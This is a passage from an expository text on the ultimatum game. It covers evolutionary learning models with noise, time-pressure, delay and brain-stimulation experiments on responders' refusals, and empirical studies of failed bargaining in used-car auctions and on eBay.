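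The outcome depends on whether low offers disappear before two thirds of responders are willing to accept them. Suppose half of responders would refuse low offers at first, and 90 percent of proposers make high offers. Low offers then disappear when about 57 percent of responders would accept them, and the other 43 percent never learn to. If only half of proposers make high offers at first, the share of responders willing to accept low offers passes two thirds while such offers are still common. Low offers then earn proposers more than high ones, and the population moves towards the subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which proposers make low offers and responders accept them.

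### How noise can protect refusals

In practice, a few proposers will always try a low offer, by mistake or out of curiosity, and responders might eventually learn to accept these offers. Gale and colleagues therefore add noise. They suppose that players must attend to many different games and sometimes learn a strategy that suits another one. In the two-offer game, players who do so choose each strategy half the time. With noise levels δₚ among proposers and δᵣ among responders, this adds δₚ(½ − x) to the first equation and δᵣ(½ − y) to the second. It also slightly reduces the effect of payoffs in both.

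Noise affects responders in two opposite ways. Noisy proposers keep making a few low offers, which push y up. Noisy responders pull y back towards one half, where high offers are better for proposers. If we look for a point near x = 1 where both equations equal zero, and let the noise become very small, we get

δᵣ/δₚ = y(1 − y) / [(2 − 3y)(2y − 1)].

For y between one half and two thirds, the right-hand side is at least 3 + 2√2, or about 5.8. If responders are less than 5.8 times as noisy as proposers, no such point exists, and the population ends up close to the subgame-perfect equilibrium. If responders are noisier than that, the population can also settle where nearly every proposer makes the high offer and many responders would refuse the low one. When responders are ten times as noisy, for example, about 47 percent of them would refuse. A low offer then earns only about 1.6, so proposers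 avoid it. Only the ratio matters, so refusals can persist even if both kinds of noise are tiny.

Responders might be noisier than proposers because they have less at stake. Gale and colleagues assume that people identify a game more carefully when they can gain or lose more by their choice. When most proposers make low offers, a responder gains little by accepting, and so identifies the game less carefully than a proposer does.

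The result also depends on the payoffs and on what confused players do. If an accepted low offer earned the proposer 5 instead of 3, a low offer would be the better choice even when half of responders refused, and the population would move to the subgame-perfect equilibrium no matter how noisy the responders were. Refusals could then persist only if confused responders refused much more than half the time.

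### Simulations with a pie of 40

Gale and colleagues also simulated a fuller version of the game, with a pie of 40 and offers from 1 to 40. They started with every offer and every minimum acceptable offer equally common, and ran the simulation until the population stopped changing.

| Noise among responders compared with proposers | Offer that nearly all proposers end up making |
|---|---|
| At least 10 times as much | 9 |
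| The same | 7 |
| One tenth | 2 or 3 |
| One hundredth or less | 1 |

When the noise depended on what players had at stake, the offer settled at 9 in all sixteen combinations of settings tested. Responders' noise was then only about two to three and a half times that of proposers. In tests of 1,600 other starting points, the final offer was 9 or 10 whenever every proposer first offered at least a quarter of the pie and every responder first insisted on at least that much.

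An offer of 9 is 22.5 percent of the pie, well above the selfish prediction but far below the 40 to 50 percent that proposers usually offer. Gale and colleagues warn, "we are anxious that our results not be remembered for this number". They found that the offer falls if confused responders tend to choose very low minimums and rises if they choose somewhat higher ones. It hardly changes even if up to 95 percent of confused players choose an equal split, because responders who demand 20 lose so much when proposers offer 9 that few keep doing so for long. More generally, they found that learning can stop far from the subgame-perfect equilibrium.

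### Copying others after a disappointing payoff

Replicator dynamics come from biology, where strategies spread because those who use them have more offspring. Gale and colleagues show that the same dynamics can also arise when people dissatisfied with their payoffs copy others. In each short period, a few players compare what they earn with an aspiration level, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between a lower limit l and an upper limit L. A player who earns at least that much keeps her strategy. Otherwise, she copies the strategy of a randomly chosen player in the same role.

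If strategy i earns πᵢ on average, the chance of dropping it is (L − πᵢ)/(L − l). The players who drop their strategies adopt new ones in proportion to how common they already are. When we subtract those who leave strategy i from those who join it, its share xᵢ grows at a rate proportional to

xᵢ(πᵢ − π̄)/(L − l),

where π̄ is the average payoff in the population. Except for a constant that only changes the speed, this is the replicator rule. In the two-offer game, suppose aspirations range from 0 to 3 and half of responders would refuse a low offer. A high offer earns 2, so a proposer who reviews it drops it a third of the time. A low offer earns 1.5 on average, so she drops it half the time. High offers become more common although nobody has worked out which offer is best.

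Binmore and Samuelson (1994), in *Muddling Through*, develop the same idea in more detail for games with two strategies. The aspiration level is fixed, but luck affects what each player earns, so a player can abandon a good strategy after an unlucky period. Binmore and Samuelson call such players muddlers, as opposed to maximisers. In some games, if luck plays no part and the aspiration level is exactly right, muddlers drop a strategy only when a better reply exists. Their choices then look like those of someone who compares the options and picks the better one.

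Unlike Simon's, this aspiration level does not rise and fall with experience. Responders can also copy one another, so each does not have to discover for himself that refusing costs money. But copying requires players to see what others do, which laboratory players usually cannot. Gale and colleagues therefore present their derivation as a model of how customs develop in society, and consider reinforcement better suited to learning within an experiment.

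### Rules that suit repeated dealings

If customs develop in society, people arrive at the laboratory with rules they have already learned. The game theorist Robert Aumann has proposed that people are often "rule-rational", meaning that they follow rules that do well on average across many similar situations, even if a rule does badly in some of them. Suppose a woman has refused ten offers of 2 dollars. Eight times the other side raised the offer to 4 dollars, which she accepted, and twice she got nothing. Her rule of refusing earned her 32 dollars, while always accepting would have earned her 20. She would have earned 36 by refusing only the offers that were later raised, but she would have had to know each time which offers those were.

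Gale and colleagues argue similarly that norms develop in ordinary bargaining, where refusing an offer can build a reputation or lead to a better price. The responder has unusually little power in the ultimatum game, so a norm suited to ordinary bargaining should give him a larger share than one developed for this game alone. That would explain why players start well above the roughly 20 percent found in the simulations.

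Evidence about children fits the idea that people learn to bargain as they grow up. Güth and Kocher describe the results as mixed, but the general pattern is that older children make higher offers and have less conflict. But older children may have learned a useful rule, come to care more about fairness, or become better at judging what others will accept.

The main objection to the habit explanation is that participants understand when they are playing only once. Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher reported in 2003 that most responders raised their minimum acceptable offers when later proposers could find out what they had accepted before. People who can tell when a reputation is worth having should also be able to recognize that it has no value in a one-time anonymous game. A defender of the habit explanation can reply that people may adjust too little, demanding less in an anonymous game than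 among acquaintances but still more than the anonymous game warrants. Gale and colleagues also expect norms to be hard to shift if everyday life has strongly reinforced them.

The reply is reasonable, but it makes the habit explanation harder to test. If responders who ignore anonymity are following a habit, and those who take account of it are following a weaker version of the same habit, the explanation fits both results. It needs to predict something else, such as how refusals change with practice or vary with people's experience of bargaining.

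### Fairness as a result of learning

Ken Binmore and his co-authors accept that low offers make people angry and that players often explain their choices in terms of fairness. They object to treating anger or fairness as the basic explanation. An economist can find some notion of fairness to fit almost any result, and fairness theories do not explain where the notion came from. Gale and colleagues regard anger as a conditioned response that survives because the behaviour it produces is usually useful. They compare refusing an offer to tipping in a restaurant one will never visit again. The diner would feel uncomfortable leaving nothing, but that discomfort does not explain why the custom lasts. They argue that it lasts because it costs people too little, and too rarely, for them to unlearn it.

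An experiment by Binmore and other colleagues, published in 1992, supports this view. Two players each claimed part of a sum at the same time and received their claims only if these were compatible. Many different divisions are equilibria in this game. The experimenters randomly assigned people to groups and used early rounds to steer the groups towards different equilibria. Afterwards they asked what a fair claim would be. The median answer in each group was very close to the claim the group had settled on, so people called fair what they had become used to. An economist who inferred preferences from these choices would have found different preferences in each group, even though people had been assigned to the groups at random.

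This shows that experience can shape ideas of fairness within a single session, but people may still act on an idea they have only just acquired. If a responder has come to see 4 dollars out of 10 as his fair share and would rather have nothing than accept 2, he has a social preference, wherever it came from. Binmore's argument is stronger as a warning against applying a preference measured in one game to another. His argument also makes it less surprising that Blanco and colleagues could not predict most individual choices from one game to the next.

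### What players do with experience

Gale and colleagues distinguish four periods. At first, people play according to norms they bring from outside the experiment. Then they start to learn, and in the long run they may settle on an equilibrium. Over a much longer time, random shocks may move them from one equilibrium to another, and eventually to the subgame-perfect one. Most experiments end while people are still learning.

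In ten rounds with changing partners, Slonim and Roth found no significant trend in how often Slovak responders refused offers of a given size. Refusals were less common in the tenth round, which may have been an end effect or chance. Among proposers who began by offering at least 35 percent, however, offers fell over time at the two higher stakes but not at the lowest. Responders refused less often when more money was at stake, so low offers were more likely to be accepted at those stakes. This pattern is consistent with proposers learning from their payoffs.

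Cooper and Dutcher (2011), in *The dynamics of responder behavior in ultimatum games*, combined data from seven papers in which people played repeatedly with strangers. With experience, responders became more likely to accept high offers and to refuse low ones. Payoff learning can explain the first change but not the second, because a responder who cares only about money should gradually learn to accept everything. Responders were also less likely to accept a given offer if the previous one had been large. Of the several kinds of theory Cooper and Dutcher compared, models in which people return kindness and unkindness fitted the data best. Simon would also have expected the effect of the previous offer, since a good offer raises a person's aspiration level.

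Experience may teach responders what other people offer, which would reconcile these findings. A responder who has received 4 or 5 dollars several times may find 2 dollars more insulting than he would have in the first round. This learning would then make him refuse more often, without any error in his reasoning.

Longer sessions do not lead to selfish play either. A responder who faces the same partner repeatedly may refuse an offer in the hope of better ones later, which Avrahami and colleagues note can produce a great deal of conflict. This reason for refusing disappears when partners are random strangers. According to Güth and Kocher, people who played 100 rounds with random strangers in an experiment by Avrahami and colleagues quickly converged on equal offers and equal demands. Information about others can have a similar effect. Güth and Kocher describe an experiment by Andrew Schotter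 and Barry Sopher in which players made more similar offers when they received advice from earlier players or knew how those players had played.

These results count against the idea that responders refuse because of a brief confusion that practice will clear up. They are weaker evidence against slow learning, because people who usually receive good offers seldom find out how much they lose by refusing a bad one. Some evidence suggests that responders learn to accept more often when an experimenter arranges for many low offers, as both Roth and Erev's rule and the two-offer game imply. Slow learning would be a much less plausible explanation if responders still refused as often after many rounds of low offers.

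### Errors that become rarer as they cost more

Some economists explain refusals with errors that players make when they choose, rather than when they learn. In quantal response models, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, people choose better options more often but not always, and the more an error would cost them, the less often they make it. In a common version, a responder who wants only money accepts an offer of y dollars with probability

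1/(1 + e^(−λy)),

where λ measures how sensitive he is to money. If λ is 0, he chooses as if by tossing a coin. If λ is 1, he refuses 1 dollar 27 percent of the time, 2 dollars 12 percent of the time and 5 dollars less than 1 percent of the time. The model therefore explains why refusals become rarer as offers rise. It also gives a selfish proposer a reason to offer more than the minimum.

But the model cannot explain refusals as frequent as those in many experiments. It implies that a selfish responder accepts any positive offer at least half the time, however insensitive he is to payoffs. The Kenyan farmers refused 90 percent of offers of a fifth of the pie. The model also implies that a selfish proposer who knew how responders choose would never offer more than about 22 percent of the pie, whatever the value of λ. Proposers' errors would spread offers in both directions, but few people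 offer more than half.

The Slovak results are even harder to explain as costly errors. At the highest stakes, responders refused 9 of 16 offers worth 300 to 370 crowns, or at least twelve hours' wages. At the lowest stakes, they refused only about one in ten nearly equal offers, which were worth at most 30 crowns. If people wanted only money and made fewer errors when errors cost more, they would have refused the larger amounts less often. Responders cared about their share of the total as well as the amount of money.

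Güth and Kocher therefore seem right that errors of this kind may help explain why responders refuse low offers more often than high ones, but not why they refuse substantial unfair offers so often. Errors can still be part of the explanation if responders also care about fairness. If a responder would rather get nothing than accept 2 dollars out of 10, a quantal response model predicts that he will refuse more than half the time and sometimes accept by mistake. Such a model can describe people who care about fairness but respond inconsistently from one round to the next.

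Güth and Kocher say that noise, mistakes or confusion cannot explain why people reject positive offers. That claim is too broad, because in Gale and colleagues' account noise means that some people have learned a rule from a different game. Such a person may refuse every low offer, however large the sum. The account has a different weakness, which is that members of a simulated population hardly ever refuse an offer once the population has settled, because proposers have stopped making offers that responders would refuse. In real experiments, refusals often continue into the last rounds. Gale and colleagues reply that the players are still learning, but they concede that their theory, like theories of fairness, gives its defenders a lot of freedom in how they explain the data.

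## Time pressure, mental load and brain studies

Refusing an offer out of habit or sudden anger takes very little time, so psychologists and economists have tried to distinguish impulse from judgement by varying how much time or attention people have. They start from dual-process theories, which hold that people decide partly by fast, effortless thinking and partly by slow, effortful thinking that can overrule it. If refusing 2 dollars out of 10 is an impulse or a shortcut, people should refuse more often when rushed and less often after reflection.

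If people reject low offers out of a considered preference for fairness, the effect of time pressure should depend on how hard that preference is to apply. A woman who already knows she would rather have nothing than a fifth of the money should give the same answer whether she has two seconds or two days. But if she first has to work out the other player's share and then resist taking the money, time pressure should make her accept more often.

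### Hurried responders

*Bargaining under time pressure in an experimental ultimatum game* (Sutter, Kocher and Strauß, 2003) compared responders under a tight time limit with responders under a very loose one. The limits were 20 and 100 seconds, according to *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (Capraro, 2019), a review of this research. The hurried responders refused the same offers significantly more often, but the difference disappeared when people played repeatedly. Anger at low offers should not fade so easily with repetition, since responders in other experiments became more likely to refuse low offers as they gained experience. More probably, new players needed time to understand the game and decide what they would accept, and after a few rounds they had already decided and could answer at once.

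Hurry can also cause mistakes. Suppose 80 percent of responders would accept a certain offer if they had enough time, but a quarter of them answer at random when rushed. Acceptances fall to 72.5 percent, so the hurried group looks more vindictive. If only 10 percent would accept with enough time, the same share of random answers raises acceptances to 20 percent. An experimenter who sees refusals rise or fall under time pressure therefore has to rule out random answers before concluding anything about impulses.

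Experimenters can also occupy people's attention with a second task, such as remembering a string of digits. Capraro lists two studies of responders under this mental load, by Cappelletti, Güth and Ploner (2011) and Olschewski and colleagues (2018). Neither found any effect on refusals, though Olschewski and colleagues found that load made choices less consistent.

Tired or impaired responders mostly refuse more offers. People demanded more after a night without sleep, and they refused low offers more often when drunk or after a task that strained their self-control. But Achtziger, Alós-Ferrer and Wagner used a different tiring task and found that responders accepted more offers at first in one experiment, with no effect in another.

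Bago, Bonnefon and De Neys (2019) had responders answer under time pressure, then think for at least 10 seconds before they could change their answers. Very few changed them, and most of the quick refusals stood. We would expect this if most responders had a settled preference or a rule they were happy to keep.

### Ten minutes and twenty-four hours

Much longer waits have produced larger effects. Grimm and Mengel (2010), in *Let me sleep on it*, had 168 students in Maastricht play a single ultimatum game over 10 euros. Every responder saw her offer immediately and filled in a questionnaire that took about ten minutes. Half decided before the questionnaire and half after it. Of those who decided at once, none accepted 1 euro and 16 percent accepted 2 euros. After the questionnaire, 66 percent accepted 1 euro and 75 percent accepted 2. Acceptance of higher offers did not change significantly.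 At the later acceptance rate, an offer of 1 euro would have earned a proposer about 6 euros on average, more than she could keep from an equal split.

Each group had only 42 responders, and most did not get such low offers, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008), in *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, ran a much larger experiment on the internet with 1,250 people. Proposers could offer either an equal split of 10 units or a split of 8 to 2. Responders made a decision and only then learned that they could revise it 24 hours later. Each unit was a euro in cash for some pairs and, for others, a lottery ticket with a small chance of winning 500 euros and an average value of one euro.

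| Offer | Wait | Refused at once | Refused after the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 euro out of 10 (Grimm and Mengel) | 10 minutes | 100% | 34% |
| 2 euros out of 10 (Grimm and Mengel) | 10 minutes | 84% | 25% |
| 2 euros out of 10 (Oechssler and colleagues) | 24 hours | 43% | 39% |
| 2 lottery tickets out of 10 (Oechssler and colleagues) | 24 hours | 28% | 21% |

A night's sleep made hardly any difference when people bargained over cash. Nine of the 40 people who had refused now accepted, but six who had accepted now refused. With lottery tickets, 11 of the 31 refusers switched to accepting and three people switched the other way. Oechssler and colleagues call the fall in refusals significant on a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that waiting can only reduce refusals. On a two-sided test, the result is just short of significant, with a probability of about 6 percent that chance would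 produce a sp​lit at least this lopsided.

Part of the gap between the two experiments may arise because the students in Maastricht made their only decision after the wait, while the internet players had already made a choice and may have disliked changing it. Capraro also reports two studies in which waits of 5 and 15 minutes reduced refusals of low offers. So a delay before the first decision seems to reduce refusals fairly reliably, while a chance to reconsider works less well.

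However, people who wait before deciding do not necessarily spend that time thinking about the offer. The students in Maastricht spent their ten minutes answering questions, some as trivial as what their favourite colour was, and the type of questionnaire made no difference. It seems more likely that their anger faded than that they found a better argument for taking the money. The internet players had more opportunity to reflect. Nine of the eleven who changed their minds and accepted lottery tickets explained that "two lottery tickets are better than none", or something similar, which they could already have worked out the day before. One of those who changed their minds said that the first refusal came from a wish to retaliate against the proposer.

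Grimm and Mengel ask which decision reveals what people really prefer. If only the later one does, we have to explain why people who were under no time pressure chose differently at first. If both do, people's preferences changed within ten minutes. An economist can still describe each decision as maximisation, but only by letting preferences depend on the responder's mood. A preference measured right after an offer may then be a poor guide to what the same person does later.

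### Responders who accept in haste

Hochman, Ayal and Ariely (2015), in *Fairness requires deliberation*, found the opposite of Sutter and colleagues. They gave 51 students at Duke University 50 offers each, telling some to follow their gut feelings and the others to consider all the information. The first group took 0.7 seconds on average and the second 3.3. When the offer was a fifth of the pie, the first group accepted 27 percent of the time and the second 7 percent. When it was a tenth, they accepted 19 and 2 percent of the time. Random answers do not explain this well, because they would also have reduced acceptances of fair offers, and those did not fall. Hochman and colleagues conclude that self-interest comes first and that fairness takes deliberation.

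The payment method weakens that conclusion. Each person received one of the offers she had accepted, which the computer picked at random. Someone who accepted only a 12-dollar offer was sure to get 12 dollars, but if she also accepted a 2-dollar offer, she would get 7 dollars on average. A selfish person who thought this through would refuse low offers, so the slower group may have refused more because they calculated better.

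Very quick responders may also not have noticed how unfair an offer was. When Hochman and colleagues let people look up only one fact, either the amount they would get or the percentage split, people chose to see their own amount 78 percent of the time. Teoh and Hutcherson (2022) argue in *The Games We Play* that people under time pressure rely on whatever information they attend to first, and that this depends on the game. Someone who has 0.7 seconds may see "4 dollars" and accept, while someone who has 20 seconds also sees that the proposer is keeping 16. Very short time limits could therefore increase acceptances, while longer ones could increase refusals.

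The effect of waiting may also depend on the size of the offer. Ferguson and colleagues report in *Fast to Forgive, Slow to Retaliate* (2014) that people refused mildly unfair offers more often when they had to wait longer, but refused severely unfair ones regardless of the wait. This is almost the reverse of the Maastricht result, where waiting changed only the answers to very low offers.

Measuring how long people take when nobody hurries them has not settled whether refusing a low offer is their first impulse. Ariel Rubinstein collected thousands of answers to imaginary games online and suggested in 2007 that instinctive choices take less time than reasoned ones. In the ultimatum game, responders who refused a small offer took about as long as those who accepted it. Oechssler and colleagues found a difference only among people who did badly on a short test of whether they question their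 first thought. One such question asks the price of a ball if a bat and a ball cost 110 cents together and the bat costs 100 cents more than the ball. The tempting answer is 10 cents, but the right one is 5. People who did badly on the test typically took 56 seconds to refuse 2 euros but 114 seconds to refuse two lottery tickets. Their first impulse seems to have been to refuse the money but accept the tickets, although the split was the same.

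A slow answer may also just mean that a person finds the choice difficult. In *The impact of unfairness experience on cooperative behavior*, a 2025 study, people took 0.57 seconds to answer fair offers and 0.77 seconds to answer extremely unfair ones, 42 percent of which they refused. Fair offers are easy to answer because hardly anyone wants to refuse them. More generally, people may simply be quick to do what they already favour. *Cooperation, Response Time, and Social Value Orientation*, a meta-analysis of 5,232 people, found that cooperative choices were quicker among people who generally value others' gains and slower among people who mainly value their own.

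### Hurried proposers

Proposers tend to offer more when they have little time. Capraro reports that Cappelletti, Güth and Ploner found higher offers from people who had 15 seconds than from people who had 180. The higher offers could come from a generous impulse, but they could also come from caution, since a hurried proposer has less time to judge how little the responder would accept.

Halali and colleagues separated generosity from fear of rejection in 2013 by tiring people with a task that demanded self-control. Tired proposers offered equal splits more often than rested ones in the ultimatum game but less often in the dictator game, where the recipient cannot refuse. Their ultimatum offers therefore reflected caution rather than greater generosity. Achtziger, Alós-Ferrer and Wagner also traced tired proposers' higher offers to fear of rejection in one study, but in a later one tired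 proposers were more selfish.

Studies of time pressure and mental load provide some of the better evidence for satisficing in the ultimatum game. In Güth and Kliemt's account, the proposer stops thinking once she sees that offering half is safe, and a person who is tired or short of time has more reason to stop there. However, a maximiser who had become less sure what responders would accept might make the same offer.

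### Scans and brain stimulation

Alan Sanfey and colleagues published the first brain scans of responders in 2003. Sanfey recounts in the article by van Damme and colleagues that unfair offers produced more activity than fair ones in the anterior insula, a region that is also active when people feel pain or disgust. The activity increased as offers got worse, and it was stronger when a person made the offer than when a computer made the same one. When the amount of money was the same, the activity was stronger before a refusal than before an acceptance.

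These results strongly suggest that responders feel something when they refuse. They do not show that the feeling overrides a preference, because someone who dislikes unfair treatment and chooses to refuse it should also react more strongly to worse offers. We also cannot identify the feeling from the brain region alone, because that region is active in several unpleasant states. A later experiment by Harlé and colleagues is more informative because they changed people's mood before the offer arrived. People in a bad mood refused unfair offers more often, but a considered judgement about an offer should not depend on a mood that the proposer did not cause.

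Molly Crockett and colleagues used a diet to lower people's serotonin, a chemical messenger that plays a part in self-control. People then refused more unfair offers, but not more fair ones. That looks like weaker control over an impulse. But Sanfey suggests that low serotonin may make money less attractive compared with the satisfaction of punishing someone, in which case it changes what people want.

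Daria Knoch and colleagues obtained the result that is hardest to reconcile with the view that refusal is an impulse. In 2006 they used magnetic pulses to disrupt the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area near the front of the brain that helps people control their behaviour. Responders then refused fewer low offers, although they still called the offers unfair. Disrupting the same area on the left did not have this effect. They found much the same in 2008 with a weak electric current, and concluded that people need the right-hand area to overcome a selfish impulse to accept any offer.

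Grimm and Mengel had interpreted their results in the opposite way, as support for the idea that this part of the brain restrains an angry impulse to refuse. If that were its main function, disrupting it should have led to more refusals. But a ten-minute wait turned many refusals into acceptances, which should not have happened if accepting were simply the impulse and refusing the product of reflection.

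One way to resolve the conflict is to drop the assumption that a single form of self-control restrains a single impulse. A low offer can anger a responder while the money tempts him, and he may need self-control to act on his anger when doing so costs him money. Knoch's responders kept their opinion of the offer but no longer acted on it. Ruff and colleagues found in 2013 that stimulating a nearby part of the right prefrontal cortex made people give less when the recipient had no power over them and more when the recipient could punish them. The area may therefore help people adapt their behaviour to the situation, whether or not that means being fair. Capraro also suspects that brain stimulation does something other than change how reflective people are.

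According to *Social versus Moral preferences in the Ultimatum Game* (2018), Yamagishi and colleagues concluded that some responders refuse offers because they look forward to seeing the proposer suffer, while others refuse deliberately to punish the proposer for breaking a norm. Time pressure could encourage the first kind of refusal and discourage the second, so its average effect would depend on who took part.

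### The social heuristics hypothesis

David Rand and colleagues offer a more general account of quick decisions, called the social heuristics hypothesis. It proposes that people turn strategies that usually work well in daily life into automatic responses, which they carry into unusual settings such as a laboratory. With time to think, they may notice that the usual response does not work there and drop it. The idea resembles Ken Binmore's view of norms learned in ordinary life. But Andreozzi (2022), in *Ken Binmore*, points out that Binmore expected people to correct themselves by trial and error over many rounds, whereas Rand expects some to do so by thinking before they act.

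The hypothesis predicts that responders will refuse more offers when hurried and fewer after a delay, because refusing a poor offer often benefits people who will deal with each other again. Most of the time-pressure and waiting studies fit this prediction. But the prediction depends on what people have learned from everyday bargaining. In Capraro's version, people intuitively play an equilibrium of the game's everyday counterpart, and repeated games usually have many equilibria with very different divisions. Without evidence about which equilibrium people are used to, the hypothesis cannot predict which offers they will refuse.

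Rand and colleagues tested their idea in 2012 mainly on cooperation. People who had to decide within 10 seconds put more money into a common pool than people who had to wait at least 10 seconds, even though each would have earned more by keeping it. Horowitz and Michalaki report in *Social Heuristics Hypothesis* that 21 research teams repeated one of these experiments in 2017, using plans they had registered in advance. Hurried people contributed 0.4 percentage points less than those who had to wait, whereas in the original experiment they had contributed 8.6 points more.

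The hurried group did contribute about 10 points more when the teams counted only people who had obeyed the time limits, as Rand and colleagues had done. That comparison is unreliable because it removes slow people from the hurried group but keeps them in the other group. If slow people tend to contribute less, the hurried group will look more generous even if the time limit has no effect on what anyone contributes.

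Meta-analyses show a similar pattern. Rand's own, *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (2016), combined 67 studies and supported intuitive cooperation. In *The intuitive cooperation hypothesis revisited*, Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues (2020) combined 82 experiments and again found an overall effect. They found no discernible effect, however, when they excluded studies that told people to rely on emotion rather than reason, an instruction that may hint at the answer the experimenter wants. *Altruism, fast and slow*, which covers 60 experiments with more than 12,000 people, found that encouraging intuition had practically no effect on giving money away.

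These failures concern cooperation and generosity, so they do not show that time pressure has no effect on refusals. But they make it unlikely that people refuse low offers because they are intuitively fair in general. *The Dual-Process Approach to Human Sociality* (Capraro, 2024), a meta-analysis of several kinds of social decision, concludes that intuition mostly favours self-protection, including an aversion to ending up with less than others. This fits the earlier finding that how much people dislike having less than others is only weakly related to how much they dislike having more.

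### Anger, rules of thumb and aspirations

Even if refusal were always the quick response, that would not show that responders are satisficers. Anger, a rule of thumb, an aspiration level and a settled preference can all lead to an answer within seconds. An angry person reacts to how someone has treated her, and her anger usually fades. A person can calmly follow a rule of thumb, such as never taking less than a third. An aspiration level is only the amount that would satisfy a person, and it can fall.

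Spending ten minutes on a questionnaire should cool an angry responder but give a rule-follower little reason to abandon her rule. A responder's aspirations could also fall in that time, so the acceptances in Maastricht are consistent with satisficing. The refusals without a delay are harder to explain by satisficing, because nobody rushed those responders, and a satisficer who wanted only money should have lowered her aspiration and accepted.

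Knoch's result also counts against the simplest threshold theory, in which an offer that is too low automatically triggers refusal. Her responders still judged low offers unfair but accepted them more often, so refusing required something more than judging an offer unfair.

Of the brain studies, Luke Chang and Sanfey's from 2011 comes closest to measuring aspirations. They found that a model based on the offers people expected fitted refusals better than a model of inequity aversion did. The anterior insula was also more active when an offer departed from expectations. But expectations can differ from aspirations, as when someone expects 2 euros and hopes for 5. In the internet experiment, responders who got the unequal offer reported less surprise than those who got the equal one, which suggests that most had expected it. Even so, 43 percent of those playing for cash refused it at first.

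Güth and his co-authors have also filmed pairs of people discussing a risky choice and a game against another pair, much as he and Kliemt had suggested. Selten and Nagel are sympathetic to the project but do not find the results conclusive.

A small change to the Maastricht experiment would help show whether the delay worked by cooling responders' anger or by giving them time to think. Responders would learn the rules, wait ten minutes and only then see their offer, so they would have as long to think about the game but nothing yet to be angry about. If they refused as often as people who had not waited, the original delay probably worked by cooling responders' anger. Asking for their aspirations before and after the wait would show whether those had also fallen.

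## Bargaining over prices outside the laboratory

A responder who refuses 2 dollars in an ultimatum game gives up 2 dollars for certain. A woman who refuses 120 dollars for her old phone still has the phone and may get a better price from the same buyer or someone else. Neither she nor the buyer knows the worst price the other would accept. With this kind of private information, even homo economicus turns down offers that would leave him better off, so we can infer less from a refusal than in the laboratory.

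### Profitable offers that a selfish seller refuses

Suppose a phone is worth 100 dollars to its seller and a buyer has offered 120. She thinks his limit is equally likely to be 130 or 180 dollars, and that he will pay any price up to it. Accepting his offer would gain her 20 dollars. If she refuses and names a final price of 180, she gains 80 half the time and nothing otherwise, which is 40 on average. If she asks for 130, she expects him to accept, but she gains only 30. So she does best to ask for 180, although half the time they will miss a sale that would have benefited them both.

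She may also refuse to influence what the buyer believes. Someone who valued the phone at 150 dollars would turn down 120 too, so after a refusal the buyer has reason to think her limit is higher than he had thought. If he then offers 140, she learns that he is willing to pay at least that much.

The chance of selling to someone else gives a seller another reason to refuse an offer. *Buyer Commitment in Bilateral Bargaining* (Kuno 2026) models sellers on Mercari, a Japanese site for second-hand goods that keeps 10 percent of each sale. Leaving aside short delays, a seller's lowest acceptable price is the sum of what the good is worth to her and the value of waiting for another buyer, divided by 0.9. If a phone is worth 9,000 yen to her and the chance of another buyer is worth 900, her minimum is 11,000 yen. She refuses 10,500 yen, even though the 9,450 she would keep after the fee is more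 than the phone is worth to her.

Mercari buyers could keep shopping after a seller had agreed to a discount, and many never paid. In Kuno's model, a seller should therefore demand more from a buyer who is still looking around. The records fit this, since sellers accepted lower offers from buyers who promised to pay at once, and those buyers backed out less often. It would not be inconsistent for a seller to refuse 11,500 yen from a buyer who is still looking and accept 11,000 from one who promises to pay at once. But she could have learned this caution as a rule of thumb after a few broken promises, without calculating anything.

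### Why some worthwhile trades must fail

In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that some bargaining failures are unavoidable when the buyer and the seller each know only their own value for a good. Their result applies when the two values are independent and the ranges of possible values overlap, so neither side can be sure that a trade is worth making. If both sides act in their own interest and are free to walk away, and no outsider adds money, no bargaining procedure can guarantee that they trade whenever the buyer values the good more than the seller does.

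Buyers and sellers both gain by misstating their limits. Suppose a car is worth 4,000 dollars to the seller and 5,000 to the buyer. To remove the buyer's reason to understate his value, a procedure would have to charge him the lowest amount he could have named and still got the car, which is 4,000. Removing the seller's reason to overstate her value would require paying her 5,000, so someone else would have to supply the missing 1,000.

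If the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 dollars, even the best possible procedure produces no trade when the values are less than 25 dollars apart. Half of all pairs ought to trade, but only 28 percent do. The missed trades are the least valuable ones, so they account for only about 16 percent of the possible gains.

### Trades lost in used-car auctions and on eBay

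The theorem gives a benchmark for real bargaining. *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* (Larsen, 2020) applied it to about 265,000 negotiations over used cars in the United States. The buyers were car dealers, and the sellers were other dealers or large companies such as rental firms. Each car first went to auction with a secret reserve price. If the highest bid fell below it, the auction house phoned the seller, and the two sides bargained. Larsen estimated buyers' values from the auctions and bounded sellers' values using their replies to the auction price.

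About 35 percent of these negotiations failed, and in more than half of the failures the buyer valued the car more than the seller did. These lost trades cost 17 to 23 percent of the possible gains on cars sold by dealers and 12 to 20 percent on cars sold by large companies. Nearly all of this loss was avoidable. Even the best possible procedure would have lost about 9 to 59 dollars per negotiation because of private information, but actual bargaining over dealers' cars lost 377 to 1,123 dollars more than that.

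The rest of the inefficiency could arise even among perfectly rational dealers, because bargaining with private information has many equilibria, some of them very wasteful. The best procedure also requires everyone to know how likely each possible value is, which real dealers may not. The mediator on the phone seems to matter too. In *Intermediaries in Bargaining*, Larsen, Lu and Zhang found that the most successful mediators were 22 percent more likely to close a deal than the least successful, and that they did so by helping people agree faster.

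Trades fail at least as often among ordinary consumers. Freyberger and Larsen (2023), in *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?*, studied 14,557 eBay negotiations over 44 products. For one popular phone, 26.6 percent of negotiations ended in agreement, but a trade would have been worthwhile in at least 46.5 percent, so at least 43 percent of the worthwhile trades failed. In the published version (2025), the figure for the median product is 37 percent. A trade is worthwhile if the buyer values the product more than the seller does. The seller's value is whatever she gets if the talks break down, which can include the chance of selling to someone else.

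Freyberger and Larsen's minimum estimate of wasteful failures was higher for experienced buyers, the opposite of what we would expect if inexperience caused most of these failures. Experience may teach people to hold out for a better price. But both studies assume that people accept and refuse offers sensibly, so they measure the cost of failed bargaining without testing how well people reason.

### Twenty-five million negotiations

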